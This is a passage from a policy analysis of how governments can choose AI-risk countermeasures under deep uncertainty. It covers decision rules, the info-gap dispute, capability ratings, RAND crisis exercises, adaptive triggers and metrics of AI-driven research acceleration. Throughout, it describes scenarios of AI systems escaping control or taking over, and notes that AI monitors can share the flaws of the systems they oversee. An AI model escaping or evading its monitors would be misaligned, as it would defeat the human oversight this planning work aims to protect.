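A standard is easier to defend when something changes at the level it sets, as when a city runs out of water. Nothing comparable happens when the chance of catastrophe goes from 10% to 11%. Officials who already favour a programme could pick a standard to suit it, so they should set the standard before they see the results.

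Satisficing also ignores how badly an option fails. Z's chance of catastrophe in S6 is 33%, but its score would be the same at 100%. The rule can also fail to reject a dominated option. A programme with chances of 9%, 9%, 10%, 10%, 10% and 33% meets the 10% standard in the same five scenarios as Z, though it is never better than Z and usually worse. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest treating satisficing as a requirement, and choosing among the options that meet it on other grounds, such as dominance.

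Wald's and Savage's rules depend even more on the list of scenarios, because their results usually depend on only a few scenarios. Without S6, the worst cases would be 12% for X, 18% for Y and 10% for Z, and Z would replace Y as the best option under Wald's rule. The largest regrets would be 3, 16 and 7, so X would replace Z under Savage's. An analyst could easily lose S6 from the list, as happened in the cross-impact example when some experts expected fast progress to help alignment. Expected loss is less sensitive to a doubtful scenario, because planners can keep the scenario and give it a low probability.

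We can't use a track record to settle which rule is best for long-term policy, because nobody has yet seen how decisions about the coming century turn out. BSPS's *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics* raises the possibility that methods like Robust Decision Making are better understood as practical routines for institutions than as definitions of a good decision. Planners could then judge these methods by whether they uncover weaknesses and better options. Mogensen and Thorstad draw no firm conclusion. They show that approval voting has an advantage over first-choice voting, but accept that some other voting method might be better than both.

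### The dispute over info-gap

The operations researcher Moshe Sniedovich has criticised info-gap since 2006, including in Sniedovich (2022). His main complaint is that info-gap tests plans only against futures near the best estimate. His *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011) illustrates this with a large rectangle containing every possible future and a shaded area marking those in which a plan meets its standard. Info-gap measures the plan's robustness as the radius of the largest circle around the best estimate that stays inside the shaded area, so futures outside the circle don't affect it.

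Two plans for shutting down data centres show the problem. Officials expect 20 days of warning before an AI system escapes, but the true figure could be anything from 0 to 50. Plan P works if they get at least 18 days. Plan Q works faster but relies on emergency powers that soon lapse, so it succeeds only if the warning lasts between 12 and 28 days. Plan P still works if the estimate is off by up to 2 days, and plan Q if it is off by up to 8, so info-gap ranks Q higher. Yet P works in 64% of the range and Q in only 32%. An earlier entry in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2009) gives a similar mathematical example, in which the option that info-gap ranks higher fails over most of the range.

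Sniedovich (2012) calls it incautious to use such a local measure under severe uncertainty, where the best estimate may be badly wrong. McPhail and colleagues agree and left info-gap out of their comparison. They add that info-gap assumes every uncertain factor becomes more uncertain at the same rate. *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory*, by Sniedovich, also disputes that the theory is new, arguing that it is a simple case of Wald's worst-case rule. For any distance from the estimate, info-gap checks whether the worst result within that distance still meets the standard.

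*What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) defends the aim behind the theory. It argues that when probabilities are unknown, trying to maximise utility may be self-deceptive, and people do better to ask what outcome would be good enough and which option would achieve it "under the widest set of circumstances". This defends satisficing in general but does not answer Sniedovich's main point, because the largest circle around an estimate can be a small part of the circumstances in which a plan works.

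A better reply is that a ranking based on the whole range depends on where officials set its ends. If the warning could be at most 30 days, P would work in 40% of the range and Q in 53%, so Q would rank first. Info-gap ranks Q first whichever range the officials choose. Q would also be the sensible choice if past estimates of warning time were usually within 8 days of the truth. No such record exists for escaped AI systems, so Sniedovich's criticism seems strong for catastrophic AI risk. A planner who uses info-gap should at least check how each plan performs far from the estimate.

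### Using several rules together

*The Best of Many Robustness Criteria in Decision Making* (2024) looks for choices that do well under several criteria at once, because often several are reasonable and none is easy to discard. One of its criteria divides an option's result by the best available result, or the reverse, instead of taking the difference. The choice can then depend on whether the government compares chances of catastrophe or chances of avoiding it. If it compares chances of catastrophe, X wins, because at worst it leaves 1.75 times the risk of the best programme (35 ÷ 20), against 4.5 times for Z and 9 times for Y. If it compares chances of avoiding catastrophe, Z wins, with at least 83.8% of the best available chance, just ahead of Y at 83.7%. Ordinary regret does not have this problem, because the difference between two programmes is the same either way.

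In *How robust is a robust policy?*, Kwakkel, Eker and Pruyt (2016) compared five measures of robustness on European energy policy and recommended using more than one. They found it especially helpful to report average performance and the spread around it separately, so that decision-makers can see the trade-off between the two.

Applying several rules together can also show how to improve the options. Z loses to Y under Wald's rule because of S6, which is also where Z has its largest regret. Suppose the government can add an emergency shutdown capability to Z that cuts the chance of catastrophe in S6 from 33% to 20% and changes nothing else. The improved Z dominates Y, so the government can drop Y. Z's largest regret falls to 7, and Z meets the 10% standard in five scenarios and the 20% standard in all six. X still has a slightly lower expected loss, 9.95 compared with 10.6, but only while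 the probability of S6 is below about 19%.

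## Which countermeasures hold up across AI scenarios

The figures for programmes X, Y and Z are invented because nobody has measured how much a real countermeasure would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe in different scenarios. Researchers rely on judgement instead. Some rate each countermeasure one scenario at a time, and others put officials through a simulated crisis and record what the officials wish they had in place.

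### Thirteen capabilities and 28 crises

The broadest rating exercise for AI so far appears to be the 2026 pilot by Mengesha and colleagues. It uses capability-based planning, in which a government works out what it must be able to do across a range of crises before it decides what to buy. The team listed 65 capabilities, each pairing an action with a target, such as containing deployed AI systems.

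The scenarios vary three yes-or-no features for each of four kinds of threat:

| Threat | Features that vary |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | whether few or many actors have the AI, whether the harm is tangible, whether AI has been improving itself |
| Power concentration | whether anyone intends the outcome, whether the actor has the authority to use AI this way, whether a human approves the key action |
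| Biological attack | intent, authority, few or many actors |
| Cyberattack | intent, few or many actors, human approval |

Eight combinations for each of four threats should produce 32 scenarios, but the paper gives the total as 28 in one place and 29 in another.

For each capability in each scenario, the team then asked whether the scenario creates a need for it, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. The team also gave two scores from 1 to 3, one for how much the capability would help and one for how much harm its use would do. A 3 for help means the capability would change the course of the crisis, and a 3 for harm means damage that lasts for years or falls on people who faced little of the danger.

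From these ratings, anyone can calculate the share of scenarios in which a capability passes a given test. The pilot used five:

| Rule | A capability passes in a scenario if it |
|---|---|
| No-regret | helps at least partly, without severe harm |
| Decisive-only | changes the course of the crisis, without severe harm |
| Do-no-harm | helps at least partly and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | helps at least partly and has no substitute |
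| Worst-case | passes the load-bearing test in a scenario that threatens human survival |

Two forms of coordination, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked highest under every rule except decisive-only. Under that rule, containing deployed AI systems ranked first, passing in 32% of scenarios (about nine of the 28), while mobilising institutions passed in only 4% (about one).

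Mengesha and colleagues suggest that if most rules still give the same ranking in a full study, a government could act before it has settled how much risk it will accept. But some of that agreement comes from how the rules are designed, since four of the five count a capability even if it helps only partly. Decisive-only, the one rule that demands more, was also the only one to rank a different capability first. So the pilot shows that the ranking depends heavily on how much help a government considers enough.

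A rating convention may also have favoured coordination. Raters assumed that the capabilities a measure depends on were missing, but that those that take over after it were in place. Coordination tends to come early in a response, before containment takes over, so raters probably assumed that someone could carry out the orders.

Another result casts doubt on counting capabilities separately. Responding to some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 rated capabilities at once, with no substitutes, while responding to biological scenarios required few. If each of the 12 had an independent 90% chance of working, all of them would work together only 28% of the time. Perfecting one would raise that to just 31%, so a government that improves its capabilities one by one would see little benefit until it had nearly finished.

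Governments would also struggle to improvise. In the pilot, the gap between the capabilities each scenario required and those a government could put together in time was 62% for loss of control and 57% for power concentration. The gap was smaller for biological attacks (38%) and cyberattacks (36%), where existing agencies could do some of the work.

These numbers are illustrative. The team did the rating itself and covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities, rating each at most twice. It did not weight the scenarios, and the method does not include a way to divide a budget. Mengesha and colleagues say they are not strongly committed to the specific ranking. The finding about the 12 capabilities seems more useful than the ranking, because officials can check it by working through a single scenario and asking what would happen if each capability were missing.

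### Measures that pay whenever AI arrives

Sarma and colleagues sort measures by whether their value depends on when very capable AI arrives. They expect four kinds of government investment to be useful on any timeline: technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways to track AI capabilities, and forums for international coordination. These would remain useful even if a new approach replaced today's AI methods, because they do not depend on a particular design. Other policies make sense only on some timelines, such as strict safety requirements in the near future if powerful AI is close, or waiting to see how jobs change before helping workers if it is further away.

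Some people argue that governments should plan for early arrival, since being unprepared is worse than preparing too soon. An evaluation institute set up in the 2020s would still be useful if transformative AI came in 2050. Sarma and colleagues reply that the same argument can justify almost any amount of spending, because someone can always point to a possible catastrophe. Early rules also have drawbacks that are hard to see. Large companies can afford to comply more easily than small ones, restrictions may hold back defensive uses of AI, and nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued.

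Even measures that would be useful on any timeline may come too late if AI advances quickly. Sarma and colleagues concede that many of the preparations they recommend may not be ready if AI reaches human level by 2029, as some company leaders forecast. For example, an institute that takes five years to build would offer little protection against a system that arrives in two. Planners should therefore record how long each measure would take to put in place.

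Some coordination can be set up quickly. Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming a lead institution for each kind of AI crisis now, and checking which contacts at AI companies, suppliers and allied regulators would take part in a response. They consider both steps roughly budget-neutral. They cite Chatham House, a London think tank, which found that governments built such networks only after the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack and COVID-19 had begun.

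The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) looked for what its five scenarios have in common. It found that AI may speed up its own development, some disruption is likely even if progress stalls, current safety methods will come under strain, power may become more concentrated, and openness requires stronger defences. In a companion analysis, CFG concludes that governments need more technical expertise, policy processes that can change quickly, and scenario work tied to specific numerical projections. It cites the EU's AI Act, which took more than three years to pass and will be hard to amend, as an example of slow policy.

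A theme can recur because it is true of most futures or because the writers selected for it. CFG chose its scenarios partly to be thought-provoking, which may have favoured highly disruptive ones. RAND and CFG's agreement on technical expertise is better evidence because they built their lists differently, though they read much of the same research.

### What players ask for in a simulated crisis

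In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, participants typically play senior US officials who have two hours to advise the president on an AI crisis that changes halfway through. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. In late 2025, RAND's Rich Girven reported 52 sessions covering nine scenarios. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has since reported hundreds of simulations.

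*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four game sessions that began with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. The players considered it an act of war if China was responsible, and wanted to prepare for a conflict around Taiwan. But if a rogue AI system was responsible, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks, and they could not do both. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. A government that had spent that week mobilising against China would have damaged the partnership it now needed.

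The players looked for actions that would make sense whoever was responsible. They settled on strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military systems, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They also wanted a fast way to trace an attack to its source. Unlike the other measures, this would help by showing officials which scenario they were in, so that a government could use a response that works well in that scenario but badly in others.

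Other exercises produced different priorities. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten sessions with 119 participants, in which an AI-designed virus escaped by accident and caused a pandemic. The players' top priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), six groups learned that China had started a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year, and then that an American company claimed to have built it already. Players most worried about falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or hinder China's, while those most worried about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China.

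Both the rogue-AI exercise and the AGI race produced a request for a government that can assess an AI system quickly, probably with help from the companies that build such systems. This matches the expertise and evaluation on RAND's list of measures that are useful on any timeline.

These exercises are better at revealing gaps than at ranking solutions. Players in the rogue-AI scenario did not know who the attacker was, so they were bound to want a way to find out, just as players facing a pandemic were likely to want early warning of viruses. They could ask for capabilities without having to pay for them. Of the 50 participants in the four rogue-AI sessions, 33 were analysts at RAND or other organisations and 17 were current or former officials. RAND staff wrote the scenario and drew the lessons from the session notes. The players did not get to use the capabilities they asked for, so the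 exercises could not show whether these would have changed the outcome. Smith and colleagues propose giving players some of those capabilities in later sessions, which would be a much stronger test.

### When a measure helps in one scenario and harms in another

Some measures cannot be robust because their effect changes sign. Putting advanced AI development under the control of a single company, government or alliance may slow a dangerous race, but it gives whoever is in charge a great deal of power. Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, explore this trade-off in eight scenarios, which they tested and revised through 26 expert interviews:

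| Result | Several actors develop AGI | One actor leads or dominates |
|---|---|---|
| The US gains power | *Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads*: allies share AGI and restrict rivals' access to chips | *The New '90s*: the US government directs development and rivals fall behind |
| US adversaries gain power | *Cold War 2*: the US and China reach rough parity and an arms race follows | *Authoritarian Advantage*: AGI strengthens surveillance and central control in China |
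| Both lose power | *The Wild Frontier*: cheap AGI spreads to criminals, companies and militants | *The AGI Coup*: systems built by a few companies escape control and take over |
| Development stops | *The Corked Bottle*: an accident leads to a treaty that both sides evade | *Mushroom Cloud Computing*: China risks war to stop a US lead |

Every outcome appears in both columns, so the number of developers does not determine which one occurs. The table measures success by American power, which is not the same as avoiding catastrophe. Still, the assumptions behind each story indicate when centralisation would help.

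The case for limiting the number of AI developers is strongest if AI makes attack easier than defence. In *The New '90s*, AI is much better at finding security flaws than at fixing them, so the government decides not to let it spread. In *The Wild Frontier*, careful developers take precautions, but dangerous systems appear anyway because other developers do not. If there were fewer developers, it would be less likely that one of them is reckless, and inspectors would have fewer sites to watch.

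If defence keeps up with attack, wide access to AI can make society safer. In *Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads*, people and organisations use AGI to protect themselves cheaply against cyberattacks. Centralisation would remove that protection and create a single target for a dictator, a thief or a misaligned AI system to seize. Merging a country's AI companies into a national project may stop them racing each other, but it may also alarm the country's rival into racing harder.

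CFG's stories show the same dilemma over whether to ban powerful open models. In "Decentralised mayhem", a research collective breaks the safeguards on one such model, uncensored versions spread online, and hackers use them for a wave of automated attacks. A ban would be a precaution against this. In "Big AI", the United States moves to restrict open models after a series of deepfake crises, and a few companies come to dominate. A ban would contribute to that dominance, and one ending raises the possibility that even governments can no longer challenge the companies.

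Chip export restrictions also have opposite effects in different scenarios. They help the democracies keep their lead in Pavel and colleagues' first scenario, but in *Mushroom Cloud Computing* they help convince China that it must act before it falls permanently behind.

Solving the control problem would remove the worst danger from AI but make AI-enabled tyranny possible, since a tyrant needs AI that follows orders. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes five scenarios for 2030 that about 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives considered at a 2025 workshop in Ottawa. Uncontrollable superintelligence threatens everyone's existence. Several competing superintelligences that obey their owners bring a risk of war, and one that obeys a single owner brings a risk of tyranny. The paper's recommendations include checks and balances inside companies,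 within countries and between them.

Researchers disagree even about whether slowing down is safer. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that faster AGI development could stabilize relations between the great powers. Sarma and colleagues describe a related dispute over whether the race or the ambiguous period before AGI arrives is the greater danger. If the ambiguous period is more dangerous, a slowdown would prolong that danger. But a shorter period leaves less time to make the systems safe, which matters more the harder alignment turns out to be.

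Counting the scenarios where a measure helps would miss these reversals. The pilot does record harm, but its assessments are based on what a good-faith government would do with each capability. In a power-concentration scenario, the government may be the threat. Emergency powers to seize data centres could stop an escaped AI system, but they could also help a president shut down the opposition's data centres.

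The invented example shows how to weigh such a measure. Suppose that moving all advanced AI work into one national project lowers the chance of catastrophe by 8 percentage points in S6, but raises it by 2 points in each of the other five scenarios because the people in charge could abuse their power. The project then reduces the overall risk only if S6 has a probability above 20%:

8 × q = 2 × (1 − q), so q = 0.20

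Here q is the probability of S6, which the analysts put at 15%, so the project makes things slightly worse. Suppose that independent inspectors and a legislature with real control over the budget halve the added risk to 1 point. The break-even probability then falls to 11%, below the estimated 15%, so the project becomes worthwhile. Adding a safeguard against a measure's misuse can improve robustness more than searching for a measure with no drawbacks.

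In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States give priority to measures that avert strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, instead of trying to win the AI race or slow it. These measures include making the AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. Resilience is unlikely to backfire, but military countermeasures might, because a rival cannot easily tell whether they are for defence or for a first strike.

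### Spreading the budget

A planner who cannot find one robust measure can combine several that work in different scenarios. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) describes this kind of portfolio for the company's safety research. If alignment is easy, existing techniques are nearly enough, and the main dangers are misuse and disruption. If it is moderately hard, a great deal of research is needed and could succeed. If it is practically impossible, researchers can help most by proving it and persuading the world to stop. Anthropic did not assign probabilities to these cases. It planned work that would help in several of them, including research to find out which one is real.

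The plan for the hardest case depends on someone being willing to stop development. According to Mengesha and colleagues, version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy, from February 2026, makes any slowdown conditional on rivals taking verifiable measures. The company's reason is that stopping alone could hand the lead to a less careful competitor. But this condition means that research showing alignment to be impossible might not stop development, even at the company that produced it. Governments would have to supply the verification, and the other countermeasures in the portfolio cannot replace it.

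Suppose the government can split its money equally between programmes X and Y, and half the money buys half the effect. The chance of catastrophe in each scenario then falls midway between the two programmes, at 10% in S5 and 27.5% in S6. This portfolio's largest regret is 8 points, compared with 15 for X alone, 16 for Y and 13 for Z. But its expected loss is higher than X's, at 12.6 compared with 9.95.

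That calculation fails if a programme needs all of its parts. If Y is a shutdown system that requires 12 capabilities at once, half the money may buy only six of them, which would provide no protection. Research budgets are usually easier to divide, because ten teams can still make progress, though less than twenty would. A government could therefore spread its research money widely but fund only as many emergency systems as it can complete.

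### Layers that fail together

Measures can also protect against the same catastrophe at different stages. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, distinguish three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from spreading across the world, and resilience keeps some people alive if it does spread. Humanity goes extinct only if all three fail:

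chance of extinction = chance that prevention fails × chance that response then fails × chance that resilience then fails

If the three layers each fail independently 10% of the time, all three fail together 0.1% of the time. Halving any one layer's failure rate halves this combined rate. This is a good reason to fund a neglected layer, where halving the rate is likely to cost least, even if prevention seems the natural priority.

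The result changes greatly if a single cause can defeat every layer. Suppose such a cause has a 5% chance of occurring:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.051, or about 5.1%

The total risk is now about 51 times higher. Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness would only reduce it from 5.1% to 5.0%, whereas halving the chance of the common cause would reduce it to about 2.6%.

Failures with a common cause are a particular problem with AI. In one exercise, players realised that the rogue AI system had probably compromised much of the world's telecommunications. Detecting the attack, coordinating a response and keeping hospitals running would all depend on those networks. Some companies also plan to use AI systems to oversee more advanced ones, and Pavel and colleagues warn that errors could compound. If the overseer shares a flaw with the system it monitors, a second overseer built from the same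 model may add little protection.

Planners can look for layers of defense that fail for different reasons. The players asked for secure communications, backup systems for finance, food and health care, and shutdown switches physically built into machines. These measures are less sophisticated than an AI monitor but do not share its weaknesses. A mechanical switch, for example, is useful because software cannot disable it.

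### Whether robust lists favour easy measures

Many of these lists include expertise, monitoring, forums and a named lead agency. Hardly anyone objects to these measures, but none of them stops a dangerous AI system. A forum can look robust because it commits its members to so little that it could meet in any scenario. The pilot's ratings support this suspicion. Measures for mobilising institutions ranked highest under most rules, but almost none remained when a measure had to change the course of a crisis.

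The way people draw up such lists may make this worse. Experts who disagree about AI can most easily agree on measures that don't require them to settle their disagreement. A licensing system or an international limit on training runs would be valuable in some futures and expensive in others, so it holds up in fewer scenarios. Governments also have limited attention, and a minister who has opened an institute and hosted a summit can claim to have prepared.

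Supporters of robust planning can reasonably reply that decisive measures depend on routine ones. An agency cannot shut down a data centre unless someone has the authority to order it and someone can identify which centre is running the dangerous system. Coordination is also cheap enough that a government can afford both it and containment. Mengesha and colleagues recommend starting with coordination, but they also want low-cost protection against the most severe futures. The few capabilities they found that only threats to human survival required were all forms of containment, covering computing power, AI models, deployed systems and infrastructure.

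Decisive measures can also do great damage when officials use them by mistake. In CFG's "Decentralised mayhem", the American authorities contain a breach by shutting down infected computers, which costs billions. Players in the rogue-AI exercise worried about such damage and asked for estimates of a shutdown's economic effects.

The reply justifies putting coordination first but not stopping there. Coordination and containment multiply each other's value, so even a well-organised government cannot contain anything without the means to do so. Experts in the 2025 Delphi study expected practical measures to reduce the risk but were not asked which ones. A planner could estimate how much each measure on a robust list would lower the chance of catastrophe in S6 if nothing else changed. If every estimate is close to zero, the list needs at least one controversial measure.

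Preparing for an AI shutdown is less controversial than carrying one out. A government can pass a shutdown law, train staff and install the switches while experts still disagree about the danger, provided it also decides what evidence would justify a shutdown.

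## Plans that change when warning signs appear

A government that installs shutdown switches before experts agree on the danger still has to decide when to use them. It can leave that decision to whoever is in office during the crisis, or decide beforehand what evidence to watch for and how to respond. Planners call the second approach adaptive planning. The indicators they watch are called signposts, and a trigger is a preset level of a signpost at which they start a prepared action or reconsider the plan.

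Planners build an adaptive plan in four steps:

1. Start now on the measures that help in every scenario.
2. List the assumptions that could prove false and ruin the plan.
3. Attach a signpost and a trigger to each assumption.
4. Prepare the response to each trigger, including the laws, money and staff it needs.

For the shutdown plan, part of the result might look like this:

| Assumption | Signpost | Trigger | Prepared response |
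|---|---|---|---|
| Officials can disconnect a data centre within two days | times recorded in drills | any drill takes longer | adopt a faster legal procedure, already drafted |
| No more than 30% of the relevant computers are abroad | share of computers abroad | 20% | open talks with the countries that host them |
| People lead most AI research | share of research that AI leads | 50% | reopen the whole plan |

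The 30% limit comes from the conditions under which the plan failed in the earlier Robust Decision Making example. The trigger is lower because talks take time.

### Water for the Netherlands

Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, combined signposts and triggers with a map of the order in which a government could take actions. They tried the method on the IJsselmeer, a lake that supplies fresh water to large parts of the Netherlands in dry periods. Their plan would succeed if, over the next 100 years, the area had no floods and ran short of fresh water no more than about once a decade.

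They estimated a "sell-by date" for each action, the point at which it would no longer meet the target. The date depends on how fast the climate and the demand for water change, so some actions have a range:

| Action | Sell-by date | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Make lake levels more flexible | 2030–2040 | minor |
| Raise the lake slightly, using existing structures | 2050–2060 | minor |
| Use water more efficiently in the surrounding regions | 2050–2070 | low |
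| Raise the lake further and adapt the structures | 2070–2090 | low |
| Raise the lake by the largest amount considered | after 2100 | moderate |
| Switch to crops that tolerate salt or drought | after 2100 | moderate |

A pathway is a sequence of these actions, each taking over when the previous one reaches its sell-by date. The Dutch could start with efficient water use, then raise the lake slightly, and later either raise it further or change their crops. People who trust government control, put nature first or prefer markets would choose different later steps, but Haasnoot and colleagues think all of them could accept starting with efficient water use.

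The Dutch would not need the largest rise in the lake's level before about 2080, but they could lose the option much sooner if people built houses along the shore. The plan therefore sets building rules now. When old sluices need replacing, engineers can design the new ones for a higher lake.

Few actions work on the day they begin, so planners have to count backwards:

latest start = sell-by date − time needed to put the next action in place

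They also need a signpost that changes early enough. Sea level, population and land use change gradually and are easy to follow, but extreme river flows vary so much from year to year that a real change could go unnoticed for a long time. Sell-by dates can also change. The first estimates were that existing policy would last about 30 years, and newer model results suggested about 50. The study was a simplified test that relied partly on expert judgement.

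London has a working plan of this type. The Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* explains that officials check the indicators every five years and update the plan every ten. Rising seas force them to close the Thames Barrier more often, and the Environment Agency warns that too many closures would leave too little time for maintenance. The first full review moved several deadlines, according to the agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*. Defences upstream of the barrier now need upgrading by 2050 instead of 2065, and officials must decide by 2040 instead of 2050 how to replace or upgrade the barrier.

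The chosen option has to be working by 2070, which leaves 30 years. In e-mc2.gr's *Before the flood*, a critic named Cloke objects that the present barrier took 31 years to build after the flood of 1953. So 30 years may not be enough, even for a hazard as slow as sea-level rise.

### If-then commitments

AI developers have their own triggers, called if-then commitments, which require a developer to add a specified safeguard if a model shows a specified dangerous ability. For example, a company might promise that once a model can give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, the company will protect the model against theft and block such requests before release. Nobody has to predict when a model will reach that point. Mengesha and colleagues note that the original proposal was also meant for states, which would need to know well in advance who would act and with what authority.

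By late 2026, many leading companies had frameworks containing such commitments. Sarma and colleagues report that these cover severe risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Some governments require companies to have a framework, but companies have mostly adopted the commitments voluntarily. Published thresholds differ substantially between developers, and Mengesha and colleagues see no reliable way to confirm whether a model has crossed one. GO-Science reports that AI systems already crossed critical thresholds in 2025.

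### RAND's triggers for reopening a plan

Sarma and colleagues give two examples of triggers for governments whose plans assume that advanced AI is far away. Such a government should revise its assumptions if AI systems can complete multiweek software projects on their own, or if they substantially automate more than half of AI research.

Neither trigger would start a particular action, and Sarma and colleagues advise against "trip wires" that automatically set off a specific response. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests designed to stay hard for years, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are difficult to choose in advance, people argue about what they mean once AI crosses them, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw.

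A duty to review a plan is much weaker than an if-then commitment, though, because a busy government could hold the review and change nothing. Under a sensible compromise, cheap, reversible responses such as more frequent testing would be automatic, and people would decide whether to order a shutdown.

The right signpost also depends on the policy. Sarma and colleagues want security measures to respond as soon as a model demonstrates a dangerous ability, even if the company hasn't released the model. Help for workers can wait until job losses appear, but only if the government has already set up and funded the programmes.

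### Five months' notice

The first of these triggers concerns the length of software tasks, which METR measures by how long they take a person. According to Understanding AI, METR hired programmers and timed them. One task, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes about eight hours.

The 180-fold growth in task length that GO-Science reports, from 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, amounts to about 7.5 doublings in 23 months, or one roughly every three months. Suppose a government wants to be ready for 40-hour tasks and has set its trigger at 12 hours. The warning time is:

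notice = doubling time × log₂(level to prepare for ÷ trigger level)

Here log₂ gives the number of doublings between the two levels. Going from 12 to 40 hours takes 1.74 doublings, which gives about 5.3 months' notice.

If "multiweek" means at least 80 hours of work, the same trend would reach RAND's trigger in about October 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* puts the doubling time at four months, which would move the date to January 2027. Governments with long-timeline plans should therefore already be reconsidering them.

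METR's tests may not be able to confirm that AI has crossed the 80-hour trigger, because their range ends at roughly 16 hours. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reported in May that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed some tasks of about that length, where METR cautions that measurements are noisy.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) has the newest figures, which cover the pace of progress at one company. The central estimate, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), is 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate comes from an index of many benchmarks, so it may not apply to task length. If it did, five months' notice would shrink to less than three.

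Officials would not have all of that time, because taking the measurement would use some of it. METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and published a week later. An assessment that long would use up half of a five-month warning and nearly all of a three-month one.

Laws take far longer. The EU's AI Act took more than three years to pass. If task length doubled every three months, a government that wanted three years' notice before AI could complete 40-hour tasks would have to set its trigger at tasks of about 40 seconds, and no parliament would start work on a law at that point. Annual reviews wouldn't help much either, since task length would grow about 15-fold between reviews.

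A trigger can therefore bring an existing law into force or activate an existing institution, but it usually comes too late to start creating either. Anthropic warned in *When AI builds itself*, published in June, that AI able to design its own successor "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

### Measuring AI's share of AI research

Whether a company has reached RAND's other trigger, AI doing half of AI research, depends on what it counts. Measured by code, Anthropic had passed it by June 2026, when Claude was writing 80% of the company's code. A stricter measure is the share of the work that AI leads. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported the company's September estimate that this share was 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, and people supervised the work. If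 the share kept growing at the same rate, it would reach 50% in about February 2027, but two data points cannot show that the growth is linear.

Google DeepMind gave a very different picture in October. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company saw no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. But in late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported.

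The two companies' figures are easier to reconcile than they look, because a share of the work is not a change in speed. Suppose AI takes over a share f of the work and does it instantly, while people do the rest at their old pace:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − f)

A share of 26% gives a speed-up of 1.35. The 12% of Google's code changes that needed no human help would give a speed-up of 1.14, which could easily go unnoticed. RAND's 50% would double the pace.

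METR estimates that AI has already brought research at Anthropic close to a doubling in speed, with Claude leading only about a quarter of the work. AI also speeds up the work that people lead, and Globaia, summarising METR's assessment, attributes the speed-up mainly to this help. A government that tracked only the share of research led by AI could miss much of the acceleration.

Controlled trials should measure this help directly, but they have become harder to run. In February, METR (2026) described a trial with 57 open-source developers that could not establish the true speed-up. The developers and tasks that would gain most from AI were often missing from the trial, so the result probably understated the effect.

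Research judgement is another possible signpost. The Next Web describes an Anthropic experiment on difficult points in real research sessions where a researcher had to choose what to do next. Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Tracking this rate may give earlier warning of AI that can run research alone than tracking code output would.

### Signposts that outsiders cannot read

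The most informative evidence is often secret. METR reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence it found most useful, to avoid helping other developers. The public also got a simpler message than the evidence supported. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of an August report by Anthropic. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. A government that had only the public version would not have known how close the estimate was to a trigger set at two.

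People who see the same figures can still disagree. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how analysts treat the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes how staff productivity translates into progress. Anthropic had estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it observed, or about 40-fold if the observed gain was fourfold. Redwood Research guesses that fivefold would be enough, which would mean the company was close to the threshold rather than far from it.

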